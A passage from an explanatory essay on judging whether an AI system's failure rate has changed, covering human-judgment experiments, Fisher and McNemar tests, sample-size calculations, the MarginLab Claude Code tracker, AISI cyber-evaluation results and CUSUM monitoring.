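The rank test is probably safer to rely on than the regression. Some people follow a record closely and others hardly at all, so 24 decisions by one person are not 24 independent pieces of evidence about how people in general react. The regression accounts for differences in how willing participants are to count on a success, but not for differences in how strongly they react to the record, so it is likely to overstate how much we can learn from the data about a small gap between groups. The difference between AI and dice is significant in both tests.

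Herold and colleagues did not examine whether the participants' answers were sensible, but this is easy to check for the dice. If all the thresholds from one to six are equally likely, six successes in eight rolls make the chance of another success about 70%, and two in eight make it about 30%. Someone who wants the bonus should therefore always choose the more common result, which gives a score of 1. The dice group scored only 0.296, perhaps because many of them thought of dice as fifty-fifty, whatever the threshold. The order of the rolls also influenced them, although it carries no information when the threshold is fixed.

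The participants only answered yes or no, so their scores don't measure how confident they were. Someone who thinks the next attempt has a 51% chance of success would give the same answer as someone who thinks it has a 95% chance. The AI group may therefore have followed the record more often than the dice group without having stronger beliefs about any particular sequence.

### What the reaction to order means for an evaluator

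The dice group committed the gambler's fallacy after streaks of successes and after streaks of failures. Its members were about 14 percentage points less likely to expect another success when the successes came late in a sequence than when they came early. The average difference was 12.6 points for the mostly successful sequences, so it must have been about 14.6 points for the mostly unsuccessful ones. The group therefore expected a success more often when a sequence ended with four or five failures than when it began with them.

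The AI and human groups hardly reacted to the order. In the regression, the AI group had a small but significant tendency to expect reversals, a shift of about three percentage points for someone who would otherwise count on a success 80% of the time. The human group did not differ significantly from the AI group. When the total number of successes was the same, people didn't expect a late streak to continue, even for a human forecaster. This is surprising because people in the earlier experiments expected streaks to continue when they attributed them to skill or intention. They may have been partly reacting to the number of successes.

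If evaluators behave like the AI group, they will not often feel that a pass is due after a few failures. But if they ignore the order of results altogether, they will miss changes in the failure rate. In the earlier forty-trial log, the total of four failures was ordinary, and only their order gave any sign that the system might have broken. Herold and colleagues told participants that one model had made all the predictions in a sequence, but did not ask them whether its success rate might have changed partway through. The participants may have considered and rejected that possibility, or it may not have occurred to them.

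An average near zero could also combine people who expect reversals with people who expect streaks to continue. Herold and colleagues found a hint of this when they divided participants by their scores on questions about probability and reasoning. Those with lower scores were less likely to count on the AI model or the human when the successes came late, while the order barely mattered to those with higher scores. This analysis wasn't preregistered, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, testers who are good at probability may be less prone to the gambler's fallacy about AI systems than the general public.

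The sequences were also unlike most test logs. Each had two to six successes in eight outcomes, and no streak was longer than five. An evaluator more often sees a system that has passed nine trials in ten for months and then fails three in a row. The long record gives her a firm idea of the old failure rate, which Herold's participants never had. Predicting a stock is also mostly guesswork, whereas an evaluator may find an obvious cause for a failed coding task by reading what the system did.

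### How people generalise from one error

Herold's participants saw predictions of one kind, but an evaluator's log often mixes tasks. Three failures in a row on three different tasks might share a cause or be unrelated. How an evaluator interprets them depends on how much she thinks she can infer about one task from a failure on another.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements of this kind from people on Prolific. The researchers asked each participant how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law and logic puzzles. Participants didn't revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the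 researchers trained a program to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds and concentrated on those.

They then used the program to predict how people would react to 10,000 random pairs. On average, it gave a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. This doesn't mean that people overreact to errors, because someone who expects a model to be right most of the time should change her mind more after a wrong answer, which is more surprising, than after a right one. In the earlier comparison between failure rates of 10% and 50%, for instance, it takes almost three passes to cancel out one failure.

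People also seem to take a question's difficulty into account. In the examples that Vafa and colleagues examined, a model's right answer to an easy question hardly changed what people expected of it on a hard one, but a wrong answer made them doubt that it could do the hard one. We would judge a person the same way, since someone who can't name the colour of the sky probably can't do chemistry.

Language models can fail in ways that people don't. Llama-2, a model from 2023, worked out who was playing which position after a series of swaps in a football team, then got an almost identical puzzle wrong. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

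These mistaken inferences matter most when errors are serious. Vafa and colleagues compared eight models by how well people's predicted expectations matched the models' real answers. GPT-4 did best when an error counted as much as a missed chance to use the model, but worst when people needed to be 99% sure before using it, because they expected too much of it. The models' scores in the 99% case were very close, from 0.379 to 0.392, so that ranking is weak evidence of a real difference. Newer models have replaced all eight, and people's expectations may have become more accurate.

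An evaluator who generalises in the same way could misread a streak of failures on easy tasks. If a person failed three simple sums, we would doubt that she could do algebra, but an AI system may fail them because of a quirk in how it handles one number format and still do algebra as well as before. The evaluator might then conclude that the system's failure rate had risen on every task, when it had risen on only one kind. However, Vafa and colleagues showed participants only one answer at a time and left open how people combine several.

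### Trust after an error

Most experiments on AI errors measure whether people trust a system afterwards, not how often they think it fails. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than a human forecaster. Herold and colleagues recount that later researchers found the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", when people thought that an algorithm was competent or that a task was objective.

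At the end of their experiment, Herold and colleagues told participants how many of their 24 decisions had been right, then let them choose whether the sequence in a final round would come from an AI model or a human. The researchers had arranged the ninth outcomes so that the most common answers were mostly right for half the participants and mostly wrong for the other half. A good score made people more likely to stay with the source they had been watching, but this effect was not significantly larger in the AI group than in the human group.

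The choices show a possible sign of algorithm aversion. About 82% of the dice group, who had seen neither source before, chose the AI model, as did about 82% of the human group but only about 57% of the AI group. Everyone had watched a source fail exactly half the time. Watching an AI model fail seems to have made people less keen on AI, with no similar effect among those who watched humans fail. A wish to try something new would not easily explain this, because it should also have led the human group to choose the AI model more often than the dice group did. Herold and colleagues did not set out to test for algorithm aversion, and they don't draw this conclusion.

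### Early and late errors

If a system's failure rate is constant, it makes no difference whether an error comes early or late. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people on Prolific to imagine that they were military operators looking for threats or moderators protecting children on social media. Each participant saw an AI system classify 14 images. For a comparison group, the system made no mistakes. For everyone else, it wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, either first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

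Average trust was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. Severity made a larger difference among late mistakes, with trust at 2.72 after a severe one and 3.35 after a mild one. When Freel and colleagues compared individual conditions, they found significant differences only in the military setting, where people trusted the system less after a severe late mistake than after a mild mistake or none. They don't list a significant difference between severe late and severe early mistakes, which would have been the clearest evidence that timing mattered.

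It can be reasonable to trust a system less after a late error if its failure rate may have changed. Suppose a system fails 10% of trials, but before each of 14 trials there is about a 1% chance that its failure rate permanently jumps to 50%. If the only failure is on the last trial, the probability that the rate has jumped is about 10%. If the only failure is on the first trial, that probability is about 1%, because 13 passes have followed it. The late failure should worry an evaluator more, but still not very much. The probability of a jump somewhere in the 14 trials was about 13% before any results, and the 13 passes lower it by more than the final failure raises it.

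People can give late failures more weight when they judge a robot from memory. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, showed 53 people six videos of a robot arm fetching furniture parts. The robot succeeded twice, partly succeeded twice and failed twice. Everyone saw the same videos, but the failures came at the start, middle or end, depending on the group. Participants rated the robot after each video, then gave an overall rating after an unrelated memory task.

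The ratings people gave after each video averaged about the same in all three groups. But in the final survey, people who had seen the failures last rated the robot's competence at 2.01 out of 7, compared with 2.93 when the failures came first and 2.88 when they came in the middle. Their trust was also lower, at 2.59 compared with about 3.7 in the other two groups. Most of the competence questions asked how the robot had performed, not how it would perform next. So participants seem to have remembered the same performance as worse because it ended badly, rather than concluded that the robot was getting worse.

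An evaluator can avoid this by looking at the log rather than relying on her impression of the session. If she also wants testers' opinions, she should collect them after each trial, because a tester who writes a summary at the end of the day may give too much weight to the last hour.

Lower trust after a late error doesn't always change what people do. In an experiment described in a Berlin University Alliance conference abstract, people rated an AI adviser as more trustworthy after an early error than after a late one, but followed its recommendations to about the same extent. The researchers suspect that many participants may not have noticed the errors. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) found that the timing of errors no longer significantly affected people's reliance on an algorithm when they had more control over how to use its predictions.

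### Losing trust without seeing a change

People can trust a system less without believing that its failure rate has risen. One of Freel's participants wrote of the image classifier, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." This participant seems to have accepted that errors were rare and still found the risk too great. An evaluator may be right to delay a release for this reason, but the decision is then based on how much harm a failure would do rather than how often failures happen.

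People may also conclude that a system was always worse than they thought. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that 90% of participants were willing to give a robot another task after one failure, but only 63% after two. Suppose a participant initially puts the odds at 100 to 1 that the robot fails 2% of its tasks rather than 20%. Each failure is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so after two in a row she considers both rates equally likely. Her estimate of the failure rate rises from about 2% to 11%, although she never considers that the robot might have changed.

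An evaluator with a long log has less reason to conclude from a streak of failures that the system was always worse than she thought. If it has failed 100 of its last 1,000 trials, she already knows that its failure rate was close to 10%, and two more failures are not enough evidence that it was 20% all along. The remaining explanations are chance, clustering and a real change. Participants in the trust experiments, however, were new to the systems they were judging, so a fall in their trust may largely be a correction of their first guess.

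Trust can vary even when the system behaves identically. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, reanalysed two experiments in which a simulated robot searched buildings and advised people whether to wear protective gear before going in. People who worked with the same version of the robot got the same sequence of right and wrong recommendations, but they could ignore its advice, so some made better decisions than others. In the first experiment, people who decided correctly more often rated the robot higher on benevolence and integrity, after allowing for how often they followed its advice. The effect on ratings of its ability was not significant, but only 78 people answered all the ability questions.

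Gurney and colleagues did not control who made good decisions, so some other difference between the participants could explain the pattern. The pattern still suggests that a tester who has had a frustrating day might rate a system poorly for reasons unrelated to its failure rate. *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design* (Protte, Fahr and Quevedo, 2020) found that people operating a simulated drone tended to mistake their own random successes for a hot hand. They decided how many times to fly the drone over road junctions, and chance determined whether each extra photograph was useful.

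These experiments are a reason for evaluators to be careful, but they didn't test how well professional testers recognise a change in an AI system. Herold, Freel, Luebbers and Vafa all recruited participants online from the general public. A professional might do better because she knows the system's history, or worse because she has seen many real regressions and suspects another too quickly.

Researchers could test this directly by showing testers long logs from systems whose failure rates the researchers know, including some whose rate changes partway through, and asking for the probability that the rate has changed. Massey and Wu did this with coloured balls, which make the correct answers easy to calculate. As in Herold's experiment, the researchers could tell some testers that the log came from an AI system and others that it came from a person or a random device. They should ask about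 trust separately, so that a tester who distrusts a system but thinks its failure rate is unchanged can say so.

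## Did the failure rate change between two sets of trials?

The simplest way to check whether an update has changed a system's failure rate is to compare two finished batches of trials, one from before the update and one from after. The evaluator knew in advance where any change point would be, so she doesn't have to correct for searching for it. She only has to test whether the batches differ by more than chance would explain.

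### Three completions in ten, then six

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

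The number of completions doubled, which looks like a large improvement. Fisher's exact test, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. Suppose the attempts were independent and both checkpoints had the same probability of completing the attack. There were 9 completions in 20 attempts, and every way of distributing the nine among the twenty would be equally likely. There are 167,960 ways to do this. We can choose three of the earlier checkpoint's ten attempts in 120 ways, and six of the later checkpoint's ten in 210 ways, so the probability of the split that AISI saw is

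120 × 210 / 167,960 = 15.0%.

The opposite split, with six completions for the earlier checkpoint and three for the later one, is just as likely. For each possible split, the table shows the combined probability of both directions.

| How the nine completions divide | Probability if the checkpoints are equally capable |
|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 63.0% |
| 6 and 3 | 30.0% |
| 7 and 2 | 6.4% |
| 8 and 1 | 0.5% |
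| 9 and 0 | 0.01% |

Adding up every row from 6 and 3 downwards gives a p-value of 37%. An evaluator who had decided beforehand to look only for an improvement would count only that direction and get 18%. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 5%, and both values are well above that.

The data are compatible with no change, a slight decline or a huge improvement, so they don't establish that the two checkpoints are equally capable. A 95% confidence interval (the range given by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time) for the difference between their completion rates runs from about 12 percentage points in favour of the earlier checkpoint to about 60 points in favour of the later one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the earlier Mythos checkpoint, but the true rate for each could be anywhere from about 7%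 to 65%.

The likelihood ratio is also modest. True rates of exactly 30% and 60% fit the results best, but they make the results only 2.5 times as likely as a shared rate of 45% would. An evaluator who already expected the newer checkpoint to be better, because developers usually improve their models, should still expect that, but the ten extra attempts give her little additional reason to.

However, AISI also had evidence from a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which the newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, and a single completion is enough to show that a model can. AISI reported in April that the earlier checkpoint could not complete it, but did not give the number of attempts. If there were ten, an exact test that combines the two simulations gives a p-value of about 0.07, which makes an improvement more believable than the first simulation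 does alone. AISI concluded that later versions of a model can "meaningfully change" its estimates of what the best models can do.

Counting only completions also discards information, because an attempt that reaches step 31 counts the same as one that reaches step 3. AISI recorded how far each attempt got, and the earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Miller and Sanjurjo used a permutation test on basketball shots. An evaluator with the step counts from all twenty attempts could use one here, shuffling the counts between the two checkpoints.

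### How many trials are enough?

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real change of a stated size. If the true completion rates were 30% for the earlier checkpoint and 60% for the newer one, Fisher's test on AISI's ten attempts per checkpoint would have a power of only about 12%. Because the earlier checkpoint completed the attack three times out of ten, the newer one would have needed nine completions for the difference to be significant.

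Low power also makes significant results misleading. With ten attempts in each batch, a gap must be at least five completions, or 50 percentage points, to be significant. If the true difference is 30 points, every significant result will exaggerate it. An evaluator who compares many pairs of small batches and reports only the significant differences will therefore report changes that are much too large.

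Before testing, she can estimate how many trials she needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate of p₁ to a rate of p₂, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number in each batch is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. For rates of 30% and 60%, the formula gives 40 attempts per checkpoint. Fisher's test is stricter than this approximation and needs about 50. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so 50 attempts at each of two checkpoints could use ten billion.

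The same formula shows how quickly the numbers grow for a system that used to fail 10% of its trials.

| New failure rate | Trials needed in each batch |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17 |
| 20% | about 200 |
| 15% | about 680 |
| 12% | about 3,800 |

Halving the difference between the two failure rates roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it, because the formula squares the difference. A few dozen trials can reveal that an update has badly broken a system, but they are too few to show that its failure rate has risen from 10% to 12%, even though users would see a fifth more failures.

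An evaluator should check whether her comparison would probably have detected the smallest change in failure rate that would matter to her decision. If not, a non-significant result gives her little reason to approve a release. Calculating the power from the difference she observed can't fix a weak comparison.

### Comparing the two versions task by task

AISI's twenty attempts at The Last Ones were all at one task, so the evaluator has no reason to pair a particular attempt by the earlier checkpoint with one by the later checkpoint. Most tests have many tasks, and the evaluator can give both versions the same ones. Both versions will then tend to fail the hard tasks and pass the easy ones. Tasks on which both get the same result affect the total scores but don't help her tell the versions apart.

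Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* to check whether a cheaper version of a language model makes more mistakes than the original. Developers often make a model cheaper to run by quantising it, which means storing its numbers less precisely. Kübler and colleagues recommend counting only the tasks that one version passes and the other fails, following a method that the statistician McNemar published in 1947.

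Here is an invented example with 200 tasks, each tried once by the old version of a system and once by the new one.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 142 | 18 |
| Old version fails | 6 | 34 |

Of the 200 tasks, the old version failed 40 (20%) and the new version failed 52 (26%). The two versions had the same result on 176 tasks and different results on 24. If the update made no difference to the failure rate, either version would be equally likely to be the one that failed when the results differed. The new version was the one that failed on 18 of those 24 tasks. The probability of getting 18 or more heads in 24 tosses of a fair coin is about 1.1%, so this is fairly strong evidence that the new version is worse.

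This is the exact one-sided McNemar test. It's one-sided because it counts only results that are bad for the new version, which makes it more sensitive to a decline. The evaluator must choose this direction before she sees the results. If she looks at which version did better and then tests in that direction, she doubles her chance of a false alarm.

If she had known only the totals, 40 failures in one batch and 52 in the other, she would have had to treat the batches as independent. Fisher's test, also one-sided, would then have given a p-value of about 10%. Without the pairing, the same results look like much weaker evidence.

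The size of this loss depends on how often the versions disagree. The standard error of an estimate is roughly the typical size of its chance error, and Anthropic encourages researchers to report one with every evaluation score. With N tasks, if the two versions have the same failure rate p, the standard error of the difference between their observed failure rates is

√(2p(1 − p) / N) if the batches are independent, and

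√(d / N) if the tasks are paired,

where d is the probability that the versions disagree on a task. Kübler and colleagues give typical values for quantised models of p = 50% and d = 10%. The quantity under the first square root is then 0.5/N and under the second 0.1/N. Treating the batches as independent overstates the standard error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

With 1,000 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for the unpaired comparison and 1 point for the paired one. A three-point fall could easily be chance in the unpaired comparison, but it would be three standard errors from zero in the paired one. The evaluator would need five times as many tasks to get the same precision without pairing.

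Pairing helps only if the two versions tend to fail the same tasks. If every task were equally hard and chance decided separately whether each version failed it, the versions would disagree on a task with probability 2p(1 − p), and the paired and unpaired standard errors would be equal. An agent that fails different tasks each time it is tested is closer to this case than a model that answers exam questions consistently. The evaluator can check how close a system is to this case by testing the old version twice and counting the tasks on which the results differ.

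### Disagreements when nothing has changed

Kübler and colleagues repeatedly tested Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 25,282 questions. They set it to always choose its most probable next token, so in theory its answers should not have varied. But when they repeated exactly the same test, 1.3% of the scores changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When they changed the hardware or the software that served the model, between 2.4% and 2.8% changed.

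These changes come from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so adding three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A language model does so many calculations that these small differences can occasionally change a token, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Other requests that the machine is processing at the same time can also affect the result.

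A list of tasks that used to pass and now fail is therefore weak evidence of a decline. When the same model repeated the test, about 165 questions went from right to wrong, but about as many went from wrong to right, so the total score barely changed.

The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. One quantised version of the same model disagreed with the original on 8.7% of the questions, but the changes for better and worse almost balanced, and its overall score was slightly higher. Another version, which stored some of its intermediate results in 8 bits instead of 16, disagreed on 9.0%, with about 1,240 answers getting worse and about 1,040 getting better. Its overall score fell by only 0.8 points, but an imbalance that large would happen by chance about once in 59,000 tests. A rule that flagged any version with more than 5% disagreements would have flagged both.

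Kübler and colleagues also report that their method can detect a fall as small as 0.3 points, citing a larger Llama model with the same kind of change, tested on 20,282 questions. This result is much less certain. They apply three versions of the test: one combines all the questions, one uses the benchmark with the worst decline, and one combines the p-values from the separate benchmarks. They flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, though it was lower in their simulations. The three p-values for the larger model were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. They compared thirteen altered models, so one result like this could easily be a false alarm.

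Since only disagreements count, an evaluator can save money by leaving out tasks that rarely produce any. Kübler and colleagues had the original small model answer 12,032 questions ten times each, with some randomness added, and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining 6,807 questions contained 86% of the disagreements for one quantised version and 89% for another.

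The shortened test is good at detecting slight damage from quantisation, but it could miss other faults. If an update breaks something basic, the system may start failing tasks that it always passed before, and the evaluator has removed those tasks. The failure rate on the shortened test is also a poor guide to the failure rate in ordinary use. It would be safer to keep some of the easy tasks and test them less often.

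McNemar's test uses one result per task from each version. If the evaluator runs each task several times with each version, she can calculate each version's share of passes on every task, subtract one from the other, and average the differences. The software company Basedash describes doing this for its own AI benchmark. It estimates the uncertainty by redrawing tasks and trials at random from its data 10,000 times and recalculating the average each time. When tasks share material, it redraws them as a group, because they may fail for the same reason.

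### A daily test of Claude Code

Many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have suspected that it gets worse between official updates. A group called MarginLab tests this every day by running the latest release of Claude Code on a fixed selection of problems from SWE-Bench-Pro, a collection of software-engineering tasks. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab describing itself as independent of the companies that build the models.

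*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a test that gives the agent 50 tasks a day. The daily pass rate has to move by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points for 350 trials and 2.3 points for 1,400. The daily threshold is what we would expect if that day's 50 trials were the only source of uncertainty. Comparing two single days would require a gap of about 19 points, because both results would be uncertain.

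With a threshold of 14 points, the daily result rarely detects small changes. If the true pass rate fell by 4 points and stayed there, the tracker would flag a decline on only about one day in twelve. It would miss even a 14-point fall about half the time. Because MarginLab checks every day, it will also sometimes raise a false alarm.

In late January 2026, MarginLab's tracker showed an apparently clearer result from a larger sample. The agent, then using an earlier model, had passed 54% of 655 trials over the past month, compared with a baseline of 58%. The person who posted the tracker on Hacker News called the drop of about 4 points statistically significant, according to a copy of the discussion on the news reader frontpage.

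This is true only if the baseline of 58% is exactly right. At a constant pass rate of 58%, the standard error for 655 trials is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 655) = 1.9 points.

A fall of 4 points is about 2.1 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. But this calculation treats the baseline as exact, and MarginLab estimated the baseline from trials too. If it also came from 655 independent trials, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points and the p-value about 0.14. The baseline would need about 6,000 trials, or four months of testing at 50 a day, for the difference to be significant. Rounding could also change the result, since a fall of 3.7 points would not be significant even if the baseline were known exactly.

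So the tracker's totals were weak evidence both for a decline and against one. An 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 58% to 54% would require about 2,400 independent trials in each period. At 50 trials a day, that would take seven weeks of testing before the change and seven weeks after it.

One commenter in the frontpage copy of the discussion identified himself as a co-author of SWE-bench, an earlier test of the same kind. He thought much of the movement in the scores could come from running only 50 tasks once a day. He would run 300 tasks five or ten times a day, for a total of 1,500 to 3,000 daily trials, thirty to sixty times as many as MarginLab used. He added that random events such as overloaded servers can make the scores vary a lot.

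Whether an overloaded server counts as noise depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If she wants to know whether Anthropic has replaced the model with a weaker one, server trouble is noise, and spreading the trials over the day would help average it out. But a customer who gets worse code during busy hours cares about the server trouble itself, and would do better to compare busy hours with quiet ones than to average them.

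MarginLab could also learn more from its existing trials by comparing results task by task. In an invented example, if the agent passed 27 of the 50 tasks 95% of the time and the other 23 only 15% of the time during the baseline period, its average pass rate would be about 58%. Most of the variation would then come from fixed differences between the tasks, so the standard error of the difference between two batches of 655 trials, spread evenly over the tasks, would be about 1.6 points instead of 2.7. The same 4-point fall would have a p-value of about 0.01, though the conclusion would apply only to those 50 tasks. The published totals alone are therefore not enough to determine whether the fall was significant.

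A member of the Claude Code team wrote in the discussion that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. This doesn't prove that the tracker was right, because the fault was present for at most three days of testing, or about 150 trials. To lower the pass rate over all 655 trials by 4 points, it would have had to turn about 26 passes into failures, a fall of at least 17 points while it lasted. The team member didn't say how much the fault had affected results. It could have caused part of the decline, with chance or something else causing the rest. Comparing the tasks tried on those three days with earlier attempts at the same tasks would show this better than the monthly average does.

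## How can results be watched as they arrive?

An evaluator can compare two finished batches of trials if she knows when a change might have happened. Often she doesn't, because a developer can alter a model without announcing it and a tool can break at any time. She then has to watch the trials as they arrive and decide after each one whether to raise an alarm. Repeating an ordinary significance test each time produces far too many false alarms.

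### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose a daily tracker like MarginLab's flags every day the pass rate shows a statistically significant change. If the underlying pass rate never changes, each day has about a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

False alarms still build up if the evaluator tests the whole log after every trial, but more slowly, because consecutive tests share most of their data. Suppose a system has a constant failure rate of 5%. After each trial, the evaluator calculates the probability of seeing at least this many failures so far at that rate, and she stops if it is 5% or less. This rule stops her if the first trial fails, or if she sees a second failure by trial 7, a third by trial 16, a fourth by trial 28 or a fifth by trial 40. The chance that she stops within 40 trials is about 14%, nearly three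 times what she intended. It keeps growing with more trials and would reach 100% if she continued indefinitely.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the problem on scores that language models had given to other models' answers. Li describes a common practice of testing a rolling window of recent results each time a new one arrives. In simulated streams of 240 results where nothing changed, this practice raised a false alarm in 75% of 60 streams from one dataset and 67% of those from a second. In other streams, Li introduced a real change after the first 60 results, but by then the test had already raised an alarm in 27% of the streams from the first dataset and 17% from the second.

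An evaluator who tests repeatedly must therefore demand stronger evidence each time, which increases the detection delay, the number of trials between a real change and the alarm. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) describes the two usual measures of a monitoring method: the average number of trials before a false alarm when nothing changes, and the average detection delay when something does. It is easy to improve either at the expense of the other. For example, a method that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, but its detection delay is infinite.

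### From Wald's test to a running score

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It compares two fixed failure rates, say 5% and 20%, by updating their likelihood ratio after every trial. A failure is four times as likely at 20% as at 5%, so it multiplies the ratio by 4. A pass multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or 0.842. The evaluator concludes that the rate is 20% if the ratio reaches an upper limit and that it is 5% if the ratio falls to a lower limit. Otherwise she runs another trial.

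With limits of 19 and 1/19 on the likelihood ratio, Wald's test has roughly a 5% chance or less of mistaking a 5% failure rate for a 20% one, and the same for the reverse. Three failures in a row reach the upper limit, and 18 passes in a row reach the lower one. The test needs about 30 trials on average if the failure rate is 5%, and fewer if it is 20%. A batch of fixed size would need 50 trials to be as accurate.

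The test assumes that the rate was the same all along. A monitored system usually starts at the lower rate and may move to the higher one later, after hundreds of passes have pushed the ratio close to zero. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page dealt with this by preventing the score from falling below its starting point. His method is known as the CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It uses logarithms, so that the evaluator adds instead of multiplying:

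- after a failure, add ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.386 to the score;
- after a pass, subtract ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.172;
- if the score is now below zero, set it to zero.

*Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), which applies the method to radio signals, explains the reset in the same way. Without the reset, the score might be far below zero when the change came, and new evidence would first have to bring it back up.

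Suppose the evaluator raises the alarm when the score reaches 4. The table shows what happens to some regular patterns, starting from zero.

| Pattern of results | Share of failures | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Three failures in a row | 100% | at the third failure, with a score of 4.16 |
| One failure, then four passes, repeated | 20% | at the fifth failure, on trial 21 |
| One failure, then seven passes, repeated | 12.5% | at the 16th failure, on trial 121 |
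| One failure, then nine passes, repeated | 10% | never |

In the last pattern, each failure raises the score to 1.386, and the nine passes that follow bring it back to zero. The system fails twice as often as it used to, but this CUSUM never signals. Passes subtract more than failures add whenever the failure rate is below 0.172/(1.386 + 0.172), or about 11%.

Independent trials with a 10% failure rate would still raise the alarm, after about 110 trials on average, because some failures fall close together by chance. *Many Steps into One* (2026) criticises a published proof that the delay before an alarm is infinite when the score tends to drift downwards. The finite delay in this example supports that criticism.

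The CUSUM is also sensitive to clustering. If a system fails three trials in a row once every 60 trials and passes the rest, its long-run failure rate is exactly 5%, but each run of failures triggers an alarm. An alarm alone therefore doesn't show that the failure rate has changed permanently.

For independent trials and known rates, though, the CUSUM is optimal by the usual standard: no method with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case average delay in detecting a change. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) recounts that Lorden proposed this standard in 1971 and that Moustakides proved the CUSUM optimal under it in 1986.

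### What the threshold buys

For the CUSUM above, a direct calculation gives the following averages when the trials are independent.

| Threshold | Trials to a false alarm, if the rate stays at 5% | Trials to an alarm, if the rate is now 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 1,000 | about 26 |
| 5 | about 2,600 | about 33 |

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer much faster than it lengthens the delay. At a failure rate of 20%, the score rises by an average of 0.14 per trial, so each extra point on the threshold takes about seven more trials to reach. At a failure rate of 5%, only an unusual cluster of failures can push the score to the threshold, and each extra point makes such clusters two to three times as rare.

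An evaluator who doesn't want to do this calculation can use a general guarantee. As *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) states it, a threshold of ln γ ensures an average of at least γ trials before a false alarm. The guarantee is very cautious. For a threshold of 4, the guaranteed average is only 55 trials, while the true average is about 1,000. An evaluator who relied on the guarantee to get an average of 1,000 trials would set the threshold at 6.9. The true average would then be more than 10,000, and she would detect real changes later than necessary.

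Even when false alarms average one per 1,000 trials, they come at irregular times, so a monitor watching an unchanged system has roughly a 10% chance of raising one within 100 trials and a 63% chance within 1,000. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) does the same conversion for a monitor that checks a language model's output after every token. An output of about 120 tokens gives the monitor about 120 chances to raise a false alarm, so keeping false alarms to 1% of outputs requires an average of no more than one per 10,000 tokens or so.

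The same trade-off appears in *KAISEN* (2026), which monitors models that predict patients' risk of disease. It ran a CUSUM on 48 simulated streams covering 16 diseases, and each stream changed halfway through. The thresholds are multiples of the ordinary variation in the monitored quantity, and the delay is counted in windows, which are successive blocks of data.

| Threshold | Changes detected | Median delay | Streams with a false alarm |
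|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 0 windows | 11 of 48 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 1 window | 5 of 48 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2 windows | 3 of 48 |

Doubling the threshold removed most of the false alarms, but the CUSUM detected three fewer changes and its detection delay rose by two windows. The delays exclude changes that the CUSUM never detected, so detection at the highest threshold looks slightly faster than it was.

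### When the old rate is unknown or the tasks differ

All these figures assume that the old failure rate was 5%. If it was 10% all along, the same CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every 110 trials instead of every 1,000. An evaluator who has seen two failures in 40 trials can't tell these rates apart, so she would not know whether an alarm meant that the failure rate had risen or that it had been 10% all along.

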